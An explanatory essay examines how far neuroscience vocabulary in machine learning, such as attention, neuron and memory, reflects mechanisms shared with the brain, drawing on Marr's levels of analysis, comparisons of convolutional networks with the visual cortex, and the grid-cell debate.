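# How much neuroscience vocabulary in machine learning reflects shared mechanisms

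## Brain words in machine learning, and what it means for one to fit

In machine learning, engineers fit programs to data instead of writing out every rule by hand. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from neuroscience and psychology, including "neuron", "synapse", "memory", "learning" and "attention". A borrowed term may name a process that works the way the brain's does, one that does a similar job by quite different steps, or one that shares only a name with the original.

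"Attention" is the usual example. *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) compares Wikipedia's definitions of the term in cognitive science and machine learning. In cognitive science, attention is the concentration of awareness on one thing to the exclusion of other stimuli. In machine learning, it is a mechanism in a neural network that calculates "soft" weights for each word in the text the network is processing. Floridi, a philosopher, and Nobre, a neuroscientist who co-edited *The Oxford Handbook of Attention*, judge the similarities "superficial and negligible".

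They may be right, but the two definitions aren't enough to show it, because the psychological one describes what attention does for a person, while the engineering one describes an operation on numbers. A person's attention also depends on some operation, carried out by cells, and the network's operation also does some job. A fair comparison would compare the two jobs with each other and the two operations with each other, which requires knowing roughly what is inside a neural network.

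### Neurons, layers and training

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

In the oldest version, $f$ is a threshold, so the output is 1 if the sum is high enough and 0 otherwise. A layer is a set of such neurons side by side, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Without the non-linear step, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. *The many faces of deep learning* (Vicente, 2019) describes this geometrically, treating the data as a cloud of points. The weighted sums stretch and squeeze the cloud, the biases shift it, and the non-linear function bends or folds it, until a flat cut can separate groups of points that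 began tangled together.

Training sets the weights. The network produces an output for some example, and a formula called the loss, $L$, measures how far that output lies from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

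$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then comes the next example, and so on, often for billions of examples.

A large language model (LLM) is built the same way on a very large scale. Engineers train a network to predict the next piece of a text from what came before, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. The network's weights and biases are together called its parameters, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) puts their number in the billions. Vicente describes a tiny predecessor from 2013, a network with a single layer between input and output that researchers trained to predict the next word. Words that occur in similar contexts ended up with similar rows of weights, so words with related meanings lay close together even though nobody had supplied the meanings.

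A biological neuron is a living cell that sends brief electrical pulses, whose timing can matter, and passes most of its signals to other cells by releasing chemicals across small gaps called synapses. An artificial neuron keeps little more than the idea of many weighted inputs converging on one unit. In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) lists ageing and myelination (the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres) among the features left out, and backpropagation among those engineers added. Rehak also compares sizes, giving some 100 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each for a brain, and hundreds or thousands of units for a typical artificial network. The figure for artificial networks is badly out of date, and size is a weaker argument than the differences in kind, which would remain in a network as large as a brain.

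Ullman, writing in *Science*, called deep networks a "highly reductionist" approach to modelling cortical circuits. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a brain word fits. A model can omit most of a cell and still keep the part that does the computing, so we can conclude little from a list of omissions until someone says which ones matter and for what.

### Three levels, four grades

The standard tool for saying so comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In *Vision* (1982), Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels of description. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why it solves that problem. The algorithmic level gives the procedure and the representations it works on. The implementation level describes the physical stuff that carries out the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026),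 a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, illustrates the implementation level with algorithms that may be carried out by Python code on a MacBook, C++ code on a PC, or a person sorting index cards by hand.

Asking at which of Marr's levels two things correspond yields four grades of fit. Clocks illustrate all of them.

| Grade | What corresponds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | The word; neither task nor workings match in any specific way | A wall clock and the "clock" on a stocking, an embroidered pattern at the ankle |
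| Same function | The task | A sundial and a pendulum clock: both show the hour, one by where a shadow falls, the other by counting swings |
| Same algorithm | The task and the steps, on corresponding quantities | A pendulum clock and a quartz watch: both count the beats of a steady oscillator and convert the count into hours and minutes |
| Same implementation | The task, the steps and the parts, one to one | Two pendulum clocks of the same design |

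A mechanism here means a system's parts, what each part does, and how their interaction produces the behaviour. A sundial and a pendulum clock share a function but not a mechanism. The difference matters when something goes wrong. Someone who knows that a pendulum clock drifts when heat lengthens its rod can correctly guess that a quartz watch, which also counts oscillations, will drift if temperature affects its crystal. Knowing how the pendulum clock works would not help them guess that a sundial fails at night. AI safety research is largely about how systems fail, so whether a finding about brains carries over to a language model depends heavily on how much of the mechanism they share.

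"Same function" is the easiest grade to give, because almost any two things match if the task is described loosely enough. The essay *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* makes a related complaint that the phrase "brain-inspired" often leaves unclear which part of the brain is meant. The hippocampus, for example, handles memory, while the area called V1 handles low-level vision. Even "V1-inspired" could refer to the responses of single cells, patterns across whole populations, the area's wiring, or changes in behaviour after damage there. The definition of "name only" therefore includes the words "in any specific way", so that two processes don't get a higher grade just because both "select information".

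On a strict reading of "physical stuff", no program on an ordinary chip could share an implementation with a brain, so the top grade would be empty. An earlier list by Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, allows a looser reading. It has four levels instead of three, because it separates the mechanisms an algorithm uses from the hardware that realises them. A neural network's units and connections belong to that intermediate level of mechanisms, and could in principle correspond one to one with cells and synapses, whatever chip the network runs on. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction and counts the study of artificial neurons and circuits as work on implementation.

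Marr thought the levels were only partly independent. It may be possible to specify the task without reference to the hardware, but the choice of algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. Marr's example was that biological tissue suits parallel procedures, while the digital electronics of 1982 suited serial ones. Chips have since become highly parallel, which narrows that gap, but brains and data centres still work under different constraints. This gives some reason to expect them to use different steps even for the same task.

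Advocates of learning from the brain mostly aim below the top grade. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind say they want the brain's goals and algorithms, roughly Marr's upper two levels, and consider the physical details less relevant. Their claim should therefore be tested as "same algorithm", and the physical differences between silicon and tissue don't refute it.

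### Where the words came from

Where an idea came from doesn't settle how well it fits the brain. Convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision in the 2010s, do draw on neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues trace their filtering and pooling operations directly to single-cell recordings from the visual cortex that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published in 1959. But a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in the image, whereas the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded differed in the layout and size of the patch of the visual field they responded to, with sizes ranging from about 4 to 10 degrees. This departure from biology is useful because a shared filter leaves far fewer weights to train.

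Engineers can also arrive independently at an algorithm that neuroscientists later find at work in the brain. Hassabis and colleagues call this validation and regard it as a benefit of neuroscience distinct from inspiration. Stories of inspiration also need some caution. According to the essay on "brain-inspired" design, even a simple model takes hours of debugging and tuning to train, so it is often hard to tell whether an idea worked because of its basis in the brain or because of the engineering. Brain-inspired ideas that fail are also rarely published.

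In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a drastically simplified neuron and showed that networks of such units could compute logical functions. According to an article in The Conversation, they meant the model to explain the heat illusion, in which a brief touch of something cold feels hot, and they later abandoned it as a model of real neurons. But it was very useful for designing logic circuits, so computer scientists kept it, along with the name "neural network", after it had failed as a theory of the brain.

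The next famous network, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, could learn from feedback. The US Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence", according to the *New York Times* report of its 1958 demonstration, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only a limited range of problems.

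The term "artificial intelligence" began partly as a way to raise money. According to John McCarthy's 1973 account, quoted by Floridi and Nobre, he chose it while seeking funding for a summer study in 1956, after an earlier collection titled "Automata Studies" had disappointed him by attracting papers about automata. A group at Carnegie Mellon tried the neutral term "complex information processing", but it failed because everyone else thought their information was complex too.

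In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to AI researchers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, starting with the researcher. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

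Mitchell revived McDermott's complaint in 2021 and extended it from the names of programs to the names of benchmarks. A benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title measures only a small part of what people mean by the phrase, yet it still leads to headlines about machines that read better than humans. Mitchell also doubted that machine "learning" deserves the word, partly because systems often failed to use what they had learned in new settings. That reason is weaker now, because current systems apply what they have learned to new settings far better than those of 2021 did. McDermott's point does not depend on systems being weak, though, since a very capable program can still have the wrong name.

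In memory research, reconsolidation is the process by which a recalled memory becomes changeable and then settles again, possibly altered. *ZenBrain* (2026), a paper on a memory system for AI agents, describes a component called ReconsolidationEngine. According to the paper's list of corrections, an appendix had said that this engine modifies stored memories, but in the production system it modifies none. A neutral name such as G0034 would have given readers no reason to expect the component to alter memories.

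### Borrowing in both directions

Floridi and Nobre give the fullest account of why this keeps happening. They argue that researchers in a new discipline make discoveries faster than they coin terms, so they borrow words from neighbouring fields, and the words keep their old associations. Once engineers speak of machine learning, it becomes natural to ask whether machines learn as children do, and a research programme grows around that question whether or not the question is a good one.

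On their account, this pair of fields is unusual because each borrowed from the other. While AI took "neuron", "synapse" and "memory", the brain sciences took "encoding", "channel", "filtering" and "signal-to-noise ratio" from information theory and computer science. Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology*, the 1967 book that launched the field of that name, compared the psychologist's task to discovering how somebody had programmed a computer. The borrowing continues with *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025), which proposes that neuroscientists investigate whether principles from generative AI, such as attention, also operate in the brain.

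This makes fit harder to judge. If a neuroscientist says a brain area "encodes" a signal and an engineer says the same of a network layer, the shared word may show only that both took it from engineering. Floridi and Nobre also say that this borrowing leads to an impoverished view of the mind. Their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of lists of terms, and they concede that the computational vocabulary gave psychology a scientific understanding of its subject that it had lacked.

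There is a decent case for borrowing words from neuroscience, and critics of the practice make part of it themselves. Technical terms come to mean something separate from their origins. People still say "sunrise" without believing that the sun goes round the earth. James Watt measured the work of draft horses to sell steam engines and fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, but nobody now takes the word to mean that an engine works like a horse. Rehak likewise thinks AI terms do no harm when specialists talk to one another, and that the trouble starts when the words reach people who don't know the technical sense.

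The comparison with horsepower, however, makes brain words look better grounded than most of them are. Watt based his unit on a measurement, and an engine of one horsepower does the work he credited to one horse. In the terms above, the word is an accurate claim of same function, with a number attached, and it implies nothing about how the engine does the work. Few brain words in machine learning came with such a measurement. The claim that specialists are safe is also doubtful, because in McDermott's account the person chiefly misled by a wishful mnemonic was the programmer who wrote it.

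### What anyone has counted

No one seems to have systematically counted the neuroscience terms in machine learning papers, so there is no percentage for how much of the vocabulary reflects shared mechanisms, though several studies have counted related things.

The closest study is *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025). Ibrahim and Cheng examined 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 and found that the share with human-like framing rose from 34 per cent at the start of the period to 40 per cent at the end. Among papers that mention language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. They do not treat all of this framing as a fault, and they credit human-like thinking with helping to produce some successful methods.

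Their measure adapts one from *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), which had already found a rise across some 600,000 abstracts. It hides the name of the system in a sentence and uses a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fill the gap more plausibly than "it". Ibrahim and Cheng count an abstract if "he" or "she" is the better fit in at least one sentence. The method detects how a sentence frames the system but hardly detects brain words themselves. Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples include a sentence about a system that "must decide" which server should take a job, while their low-scoring examples include one about AI models that mimic human cognition.

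Citations are another proxy. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on language processing. Computer science received 81.8 per cent of them and psychology 2.6 per cent, less than psychology gets from the average field. These figures at least measure influence in the right direction, from the study of minds to machine learning. They suggest that most researchers who write "attention" or "memory" are not drawing on psychology, although citation counts don't record which words the papers used.

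Some studies measure the reverse, how often AI appears in neuroscience. In *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) found AI keywords in 26,374 of roughly 855,700 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2019, or 3 per cent overall and about 10 per cent at the end of the period. Many of those papers presumably use AI as a tool for analysing brain data, which has no bearing on whether "neuron" is a good name for a weighted sum.

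The only count of how readers interpret a brain word comes from law. The article in The Conversation reports a review of nearly 50 papers in Australian law journals, from 2015 to 2021, that used the term "neural network". Two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and most of those said that AI systems actually replicate the function of human minds or brains. Three papers discussed the mathematics. The sample is small and comes from outside machine learning, but it supports Rehak's worry about terms that move into other fields. Such interpretations can also affect court rulings. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*, an Australian judge reasoned by analogy with human neurons that an AI system could be considered autonomous and so might qualify as an inventor. The Full Federal Court later overturned the decision.

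A proper count of brain words in machine learning would be hard to carry out. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), a study of how deep learning spread through the sciences, had to check its results against less ambiguous phrases such as "convolutional neural network", because "neural network" in an abstract may mean the biological kind. "Attention" and "memory" would be even harder to count, since both are also ordinary English words. Even a perfect count would give only the frequency of each word. Judging whether a word fits requires comparing what is known about the network and the brain, term by term.

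## What evidence would show a shared mechanism

To claim that a network and a brain share a mechanism is to claim that their parts and causal relations match, so testing the claim requires a standard for what counts as a match. Much of the debate starts from a standard for models in neuroscience that the philosophers Kaplan and Craver proposed in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a model explains something the brain does only if it maps onto the mechanism responsible. Its variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components.

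The nerve impulse illustrates Kaplan and Craver's two conditions. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes how sodium channels in the cell's membrane open and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage. Potassium channels then open and potassium rushes out, which lowers it again. A model with a variable for each type of channel, in which opening the sodium channels raises the voltage, meets both conditions. A curve fitted to the recorded voltages meets neither, even if it fits them closely.

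It is less clear how much of a model has to map onto a mechanism. Ross quotes a separate paper in which Kaplan requires only that at least one variable correspond to at least one component, which is very easy to meet. The requirement is more useful for asking which parts and relations correspond than as a pass-or-fail test. Ross also rejects it as a general rule for explanation. Some models of neural firing have just two variables, one for whatever drives the voltage up and one for whatever brings it back, and they explain why neurons with different ion channels behave alike. Ross may well be right about explanation, but a model that fits many different mechanisms equally well can't show that two systems have the same one, so claims of a shared mechanism still need to meet the requirement.

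Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, adapt it to neural networks and add two conditions. The model has to run, meaning that it performs the task on new inputs. And any mapping from the model to a brain should use the same kind of transformation that neuroscientists need to map one animal's brain onto another's. Neurons don't match one to one even between two monkeys, so a network's units shouldn't have to match a monkey's neurons one to one. For the grade of "same implementation", this suggests matching kinds of cell and connection, since two animals of the same species would fail a test on individual cells. Cao and Yamins also tie any match to a particular capacity, so it doesn't matter that a drug wouldn't work on an artificial network if the question is how a system recognises objects at a glance.

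### Five kinds of evidence

A similar purpose is the weakest evidence, since a sundial and a pendulum clock both tell the time but work differently. Similar behaviour is somewhat better evidence, especially if it extends to mistakes. Two systems can reach the same correct answers by different means because the task determines those answers, but sharing the same odd errors suggests a common mechanism. According to Cao and Yamins, networks that name objects in photographs well also make errors that largely, though not completely, match people's.

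Researchers next compare what happens inside the model and the brain, usually by checking whether the model's activity predicts brain recordings. A successful prediction shows only a correlation. To test the causal half of Kaplan and Craver's requirement, researchers have to change a part of the network and its supposed counterpart in the brain, then see whether the same things go wrong. Even this test can mislead, because damage to quite different parts may spoil the same behaviour.

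The strongest evidence is a new prediction about the brain that experiments then confirm. A designer who already knows what the recordings look like can adjust a model, perhaps without noticing, until it reproduces them, but can't do this with results nobody has yet. This ranking is rough, though, because a very peculiar shared error can be stronger evidence than a vague match to brain recordings.

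### How to score a prediction of brain activity

Suppose researchers show a monkey a thousand photographs while recording from its visual cortex, and then run the same photographs through a network. The commonest way to compare the two is linear regression. For each neuron, the researchers look for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduces the neuron's firing rate:

$$\hat{r}(\text{image}) = b + \sum_j w_j \, m_j(\text{image})$$

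Here $m_j$ is the activity of unit $j$. The researchers fit the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ on some of the photographs, predict the neuron's response to the rest, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Cao and Yamins defend the weighted sum by arguing that a neuron further along the pathway can do little more than add up its weighted inputs, so the sum fairly measures what information is readily available.

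Neurons respond a little differently each time the same image is shown, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, one for the neuron's responses and one for the regression's predictions. If those are 0.64 and 0.81, a raw correlation of 0.54 becomes 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75. The model's score is the median corrected correlation over all the neurons.

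Representational similarity analysis compares a network with the brain without fitting weights. For every pair of images, researchers measure how different the brain's responses are, which gives 4,950 numbers for 100 images. They do the same for the network and correlate the two lists. A high correlation means that images that produce similar activity in the network also tend to produce similar activity in the brain.

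Both methods can give the same score to models that work differently. In the invented example below, the first model has a unit that responds to a cat's outline (the shape unit) and the second has a unit that responds to cat fur (the texture unit). Regression on the first four photographs gives a predicted rate of 10 + 4 × (shape unit) for the first model and 10 + 8 × (texture unit) for the second.

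| Image | Shape unit | Texture unit | Neuron, spikes per second | Shape model predicts | Texture model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant photo 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Elephant photo 2 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Cat photo 1 | 8 | 4 | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| Cat photo 2 | 10 | 5 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| New elephant photo | 4 | 2 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| New cat photo | 6 | 3 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| Cat outline filled with elephant skin | 10 | 0 | 46 | 50 | 10 |
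| Elephant outline filled with cat fur | 0 | 5 | 14 | 10 | 50 |

Each model accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variance in the neuron's firing on the first four photographs. Testing on new photographs doesn't help, because cat outlines and cat fur appear together in ordinary photographs, so the two models still make identical predictions. Representational similarity can't separate them either, because the difference between any two photographs is exactly twice as large in the shape unit as in the texture unit, and doubling every difference doesn't change the correlation. The models' predictions differ only on the two artificial images, where the shape model is off by 4 spikes per second and the texture model by 36.

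Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflict, including a cat with an elephant's skin. They reported in 2019 that people classified the images by shape, while standard networks of the time mostly used texture. A good score on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this difference. Feather and colleagues note that some of the gaps between networks and people have since narrowed.

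### Running the inference backwards

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that many papers conclude that a model works the way the brain does because it predicts data from the brain. A model that works the way the brain does will predict such data, but a model that predicts the data may work differently. The mistake is called affirming the consequent, and it is like concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when somebody may have been washing a car. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary paper on mouse neurons whose activity correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

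They also point out an inconsistency. If success at prediction showed that a model sees as people do, a glaring failure should show that it doesn't. But when imperceptible changes to the pixels make a network label a panda as a gibbon, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs different training or an extra component, and they still claim that it sees as people do.

An obvious reply is that all empirical science argues from effects back to causes. Guest and Martin more or less grant this, since they note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy. What makes such an inference good or bad is how easily something else could have produced the same data:

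$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{different})}$$

Suppose 95 per cent of networks with the brain's mechanism would get a high prediction score, but so would 90 per cent of networks without it. A high score then multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by only 1.06. If just 5 per cent of networks without the mechanism would score that well, a high score multiplies the odds by 19. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from prediction, provided someone has checked how well networks without the mechanism score.

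### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Hubel and Wiesel found that many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond best to an edge at a particular angle. What they called simple cells respond only when the edge is in a particular position, while complex cells keep responding when it shifts slightly. They suggested that a complex cell pools the signals of several simple cells. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima used this scheme in the neocognitron, a network that recognises patterns such as written characters wherever they appear. It alternates layers of "S-cells", which detect features, with layers of "C-cells", which respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells does. Modern convolutional networks keep this alternation as filtering and pooling, but engineers train them with backpropagation, which Fukushima did not use.

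The origin is clear, and there is also a reasonable case that the parts of a convolutional network correspond to parts of the visual system. Cao and Yamins point out that the edge-detecting cells of V1 can be described quite compactly as a convolution, in which each small patch of the image is multiplied by a fixed set of striped patterns, followed by a threshold. They admit that this description is too simple, but it predicts a lot about how the cells respond. Sharing filters across locations also has some biological basis, because the mix of response types is much the same at each location in a visual area. However, a convolutional network keeps its filters identical by using a single set of weights everywhere, and this method has no known counterpart in the brain.

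Higher visual areas were harder to model. Cao and Yamins describe how, until about 2010, nobody could find a simple formula for the filters there. Researchers made progress by training networks only to categorise photographs, then using regression to test whether the networks' units predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the pathway for recognising objects. The units predicted these responses better than earlier hand-designed models did. This is more impressive than an ordinary fit because the neural recordings were used only in the final regression, not to train the network.

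In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a public ranking called Brain-Score, which combines how well a model predicts recordings from macaque visual areas with how well it reproduces people's pattern of mistakes. A common worry is that researchers will tune their models to such rankings. Feather and colleagues answer that scores of this kind have levelled off or even fallen, which would be surprising if they were easy to raise by tuning. This trend also suggests that making networks better at vision no longer makes them more like a brain.

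Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known attack on this research in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, published in 2023 alongside replies from other researchers. They objected that many properties vary together in the benchmarks' image sets, so a model can score well for the wrong reasons, as the texture model does above. They also argued that the networks reproduce few of the findings from decades of psychology experiments that change one property at a time. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. Feather and colleagues take a similar view. They accept that networks often fail to behave as people do, and regard controlled experiments as one more measure to add to the list.

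Feather and colleagues disagree more with a later paper by Malhotra and Bowers, which claimed that networks predict the inferior temporal cortex largely by processing the backgrounds of the images. They reply that neurons there carry information about more than an object's category, so a model that responds to backgrounds may be doing what the neurons do. Their reply is fair, and it shows why researchers need to know what they would have predicted from another animal's neurons before calling something a model's mistake.

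Bowers and colleagues are right about what a benchmark score can establish, but the evidence for convolutional networks goes beyond scores. Feather and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used a network to design new images that would drive particular neurons as hard as possible, and the neurons responded. These experiments tested the network's predictions on images that no animal had seen. The method could also distinguish the two models in the table, since it would produce a cat's outline from one and a patch of fur from the other. Together, the results support "same algorithm" in a coarse sense, meaning repeated stages of local filters, thresholds and pooling, for roughly the first fifth of a second of seeing. They don't show that the filters arise in the same way, and they don't cover the feedback connections that standard convolutional networks leave out.

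### Grid cells

A similar argument went wrong for grid cells. These cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which feeds into the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places as an animal moves around, and those places form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share the same lattice spacing, which grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next. One theory is that grid cells exist for path integration, which means tracking your position by adding up your own movements.

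In 2018, two teams reported that grid-like units appear in recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves at each step) trained to track position from movement. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, gave their networks velocity as input and described the result as surprising. Banino and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Nature* that grid-like patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, brains might have grid cells because they path integrate.

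Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how general the result was. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the training algorithm and the format of the position output. Most learned to do this with an error under 10 centimetres. Few developed units resembling grid cells, even though the team concentrated its search on settings that had worked before and counted a network as a possible success if one unit passed the threshold.

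Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the format of their output. Networks that output coordinates developed none. Others output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is active around one spot in the arena. These networks also developed no grid cells when that activity was a simple bump, but they did when the designers surrounded each bump with a ring of suppressed activity of a particular shape. Real place cells have no such ring, and they often have several active spots, which vary in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells similarly varied spots, the grid cells disappeared, although the networks tracked position as well as before.

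The reason the ring matters is mathematical. A bump with a ring around it is one bell curve minus a wider one:

$$f(x) = \alpha_E \, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I \, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

In older, hand-built models of grid cells, $f$ describes how strongly a cell excites or inhibits its neighbour at distance $x$, and activity settles into whichever repeating pattern $f$ amplifies most. Training has a similar effect, with the correlations between the target outputs in the role of $f$. Without the second term, the most amplified pattern is a uniform one that never repeats. With a suitable second term, along one dimension, the pattern repeats every $2\pi/k^*$, where

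$$k^{*2} = \frac{2}{\sigma_I^2 - \sigma_E^2} \, \ln \frac{\alpha_I \sigma_I^3}{\alpha_E \sigma_E^3}$$

If the inner curve is 10 centimetres wide and the outer one is 20 centimetres wide and half as strong, the grid spacing is about 65 centimetres. The designer chooses all of these numbers. As expected, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the targets set the grid spacing, and that almost every network had only one module.

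The link between targets and grids comes from *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, the main defenders of the original claim. They think the theory explains when and why grid cells appear, and they report that their trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do. They also published a response to the 2022 study. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), Sorscher's group argued that the theory already covered the new results and that plain bumps can produce lattices after all, and released new code for the second point. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran the code, it produced square lattices instead of triangular ones, and only with a high rate of dropout, a technique that randomly switches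 off units during training. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared and path integration worked just as well.

Both sides agree that the shape of the targets matters, so the dispute is largely about whether to call it a finding or an assumption. In the defenders' own work, a shallow network that receives no information about movement also develops grid-like units when trained on the same targets. This result seems decisive, because it means path integration isn't what produces the grids in these models. One of the reviewers of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a survey of grid cell theories, explains the underlying problem. A model can support a theory about what grid cells are for if its biological assumptions are secure, or help identify the biological details if the function is secure, but it can't do both at once.

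Real grid cells may still serve path integration, and theorists have since obtained several modules by adding other requirements for the neural code. But the older hand-built models have a better record of prediction. In those models, the wiring fixes the relationship between any two grid cells in a module, so they predicted that it would stay the same in every environment and every state of the animal. Recordings later confirmed this, even during sleep.

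One puzzle remains. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues had reported that networks of the disputed kind predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice do. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the networks might simply offer the regression more varied ingredients. They measured variety with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

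where each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one independent direction of the network's activity. Four equal directions give a ratio of 4, and one dominant direction gives a ratio near 1. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mice better, and other groups found the same trend in macaque vision and human hearing. Feather and colleagues, who include Nayebi, reply that one of the mouse models scores well with a low ratio, that several other studies find no such trend, and that a brain may need varied activity anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves called the correlation weak evidence, and the question is still open.

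### As close as one brain is to another

Feather and colleagues also propose a standard for when a model is good enough, the NeuroAI Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if its conversation can't be distinguished from a person's. The NeuroAI version also requires a model's internal activity to be indistinguishable from a brain's, allowing for differences between brains. Researchers choose a measure of distance and apply it to every pair of animals, then to the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

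This improves on a bare score because it gives the score a baseline. By this measure, models reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between animals on common tests of macaque inferior temporal cortex and on mouse visual cortex, and they come close in the rodent entorhinal cortex. They fall well short in the macaque's dorsomedial frontal cortex and in human hearing and language. Feather and colleagues conclude that some standard datasets leave models little room to improve and that the field needs harder ones. They would apply the same reasoning to AI safety research on the insides of networks, where a mechanism found in one network should also appear in others, or it may be a quirk of that network.

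The entorhinal result, which comes from Nayebi's study, calls for caution, however, because networks with few grid cells, a single module and unrealistic place cells come close to passing. The result is partly defensible, since the entorhinal cortex contains many cells that are not grid cells, and models built only from grid cells predict it poorly. A network could therefore model the region well as a whole while modelling its grid cells badly. But the overall score is weak evidence about whether the network navigates the way the brain does.

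The test can also miss differences between models if its images do not reveal them. On ordinary photographs, for example, the shape model and the texture model would pass or fail together. Small samples make the test easier to pass, since a statistical test with little data seldom finds a difference, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that poor data can make the standard too lenient. They place the test at Marr's algorithmic level, but it mainly compares representations, not the steps that transform them. It does not require researchers to disturb a part of the model and the matching part of the brain and compare the results, and it does not cover how either system learned.

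### A checklist for claims of fit

Papers that borrow from the brain usually add a brain-derived component to a system and report that the system improved. They often don't test the same system with an ordinary component of equal size in its place, tuned for just as long. If the ordinary version does equally well, the biology wasn't responsible for the improvement. If it does worse, the brain-derived component is useful, but it may still work quite differently from its namesake.

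1. Which parts of the system correspond to which parts of the brain, and which causal relations between them carry over?
2. Would the tests have come out differently if the system worked in some other plausible way?
3. How well do simple alternatives score, such as an untrained network or filtered noise, and how well does one brain predict another?
4. What happens to the result when the designers replace the brain-derived part with an ordinary one?
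5. Does disturbing a part of the system have the same effects as disturbing its counterpart in the brain?
6. Has the system predicted anything about the brain that nobody knew when its designers built it, and did the prediction hold up?

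## Reward prediction error and dopamine

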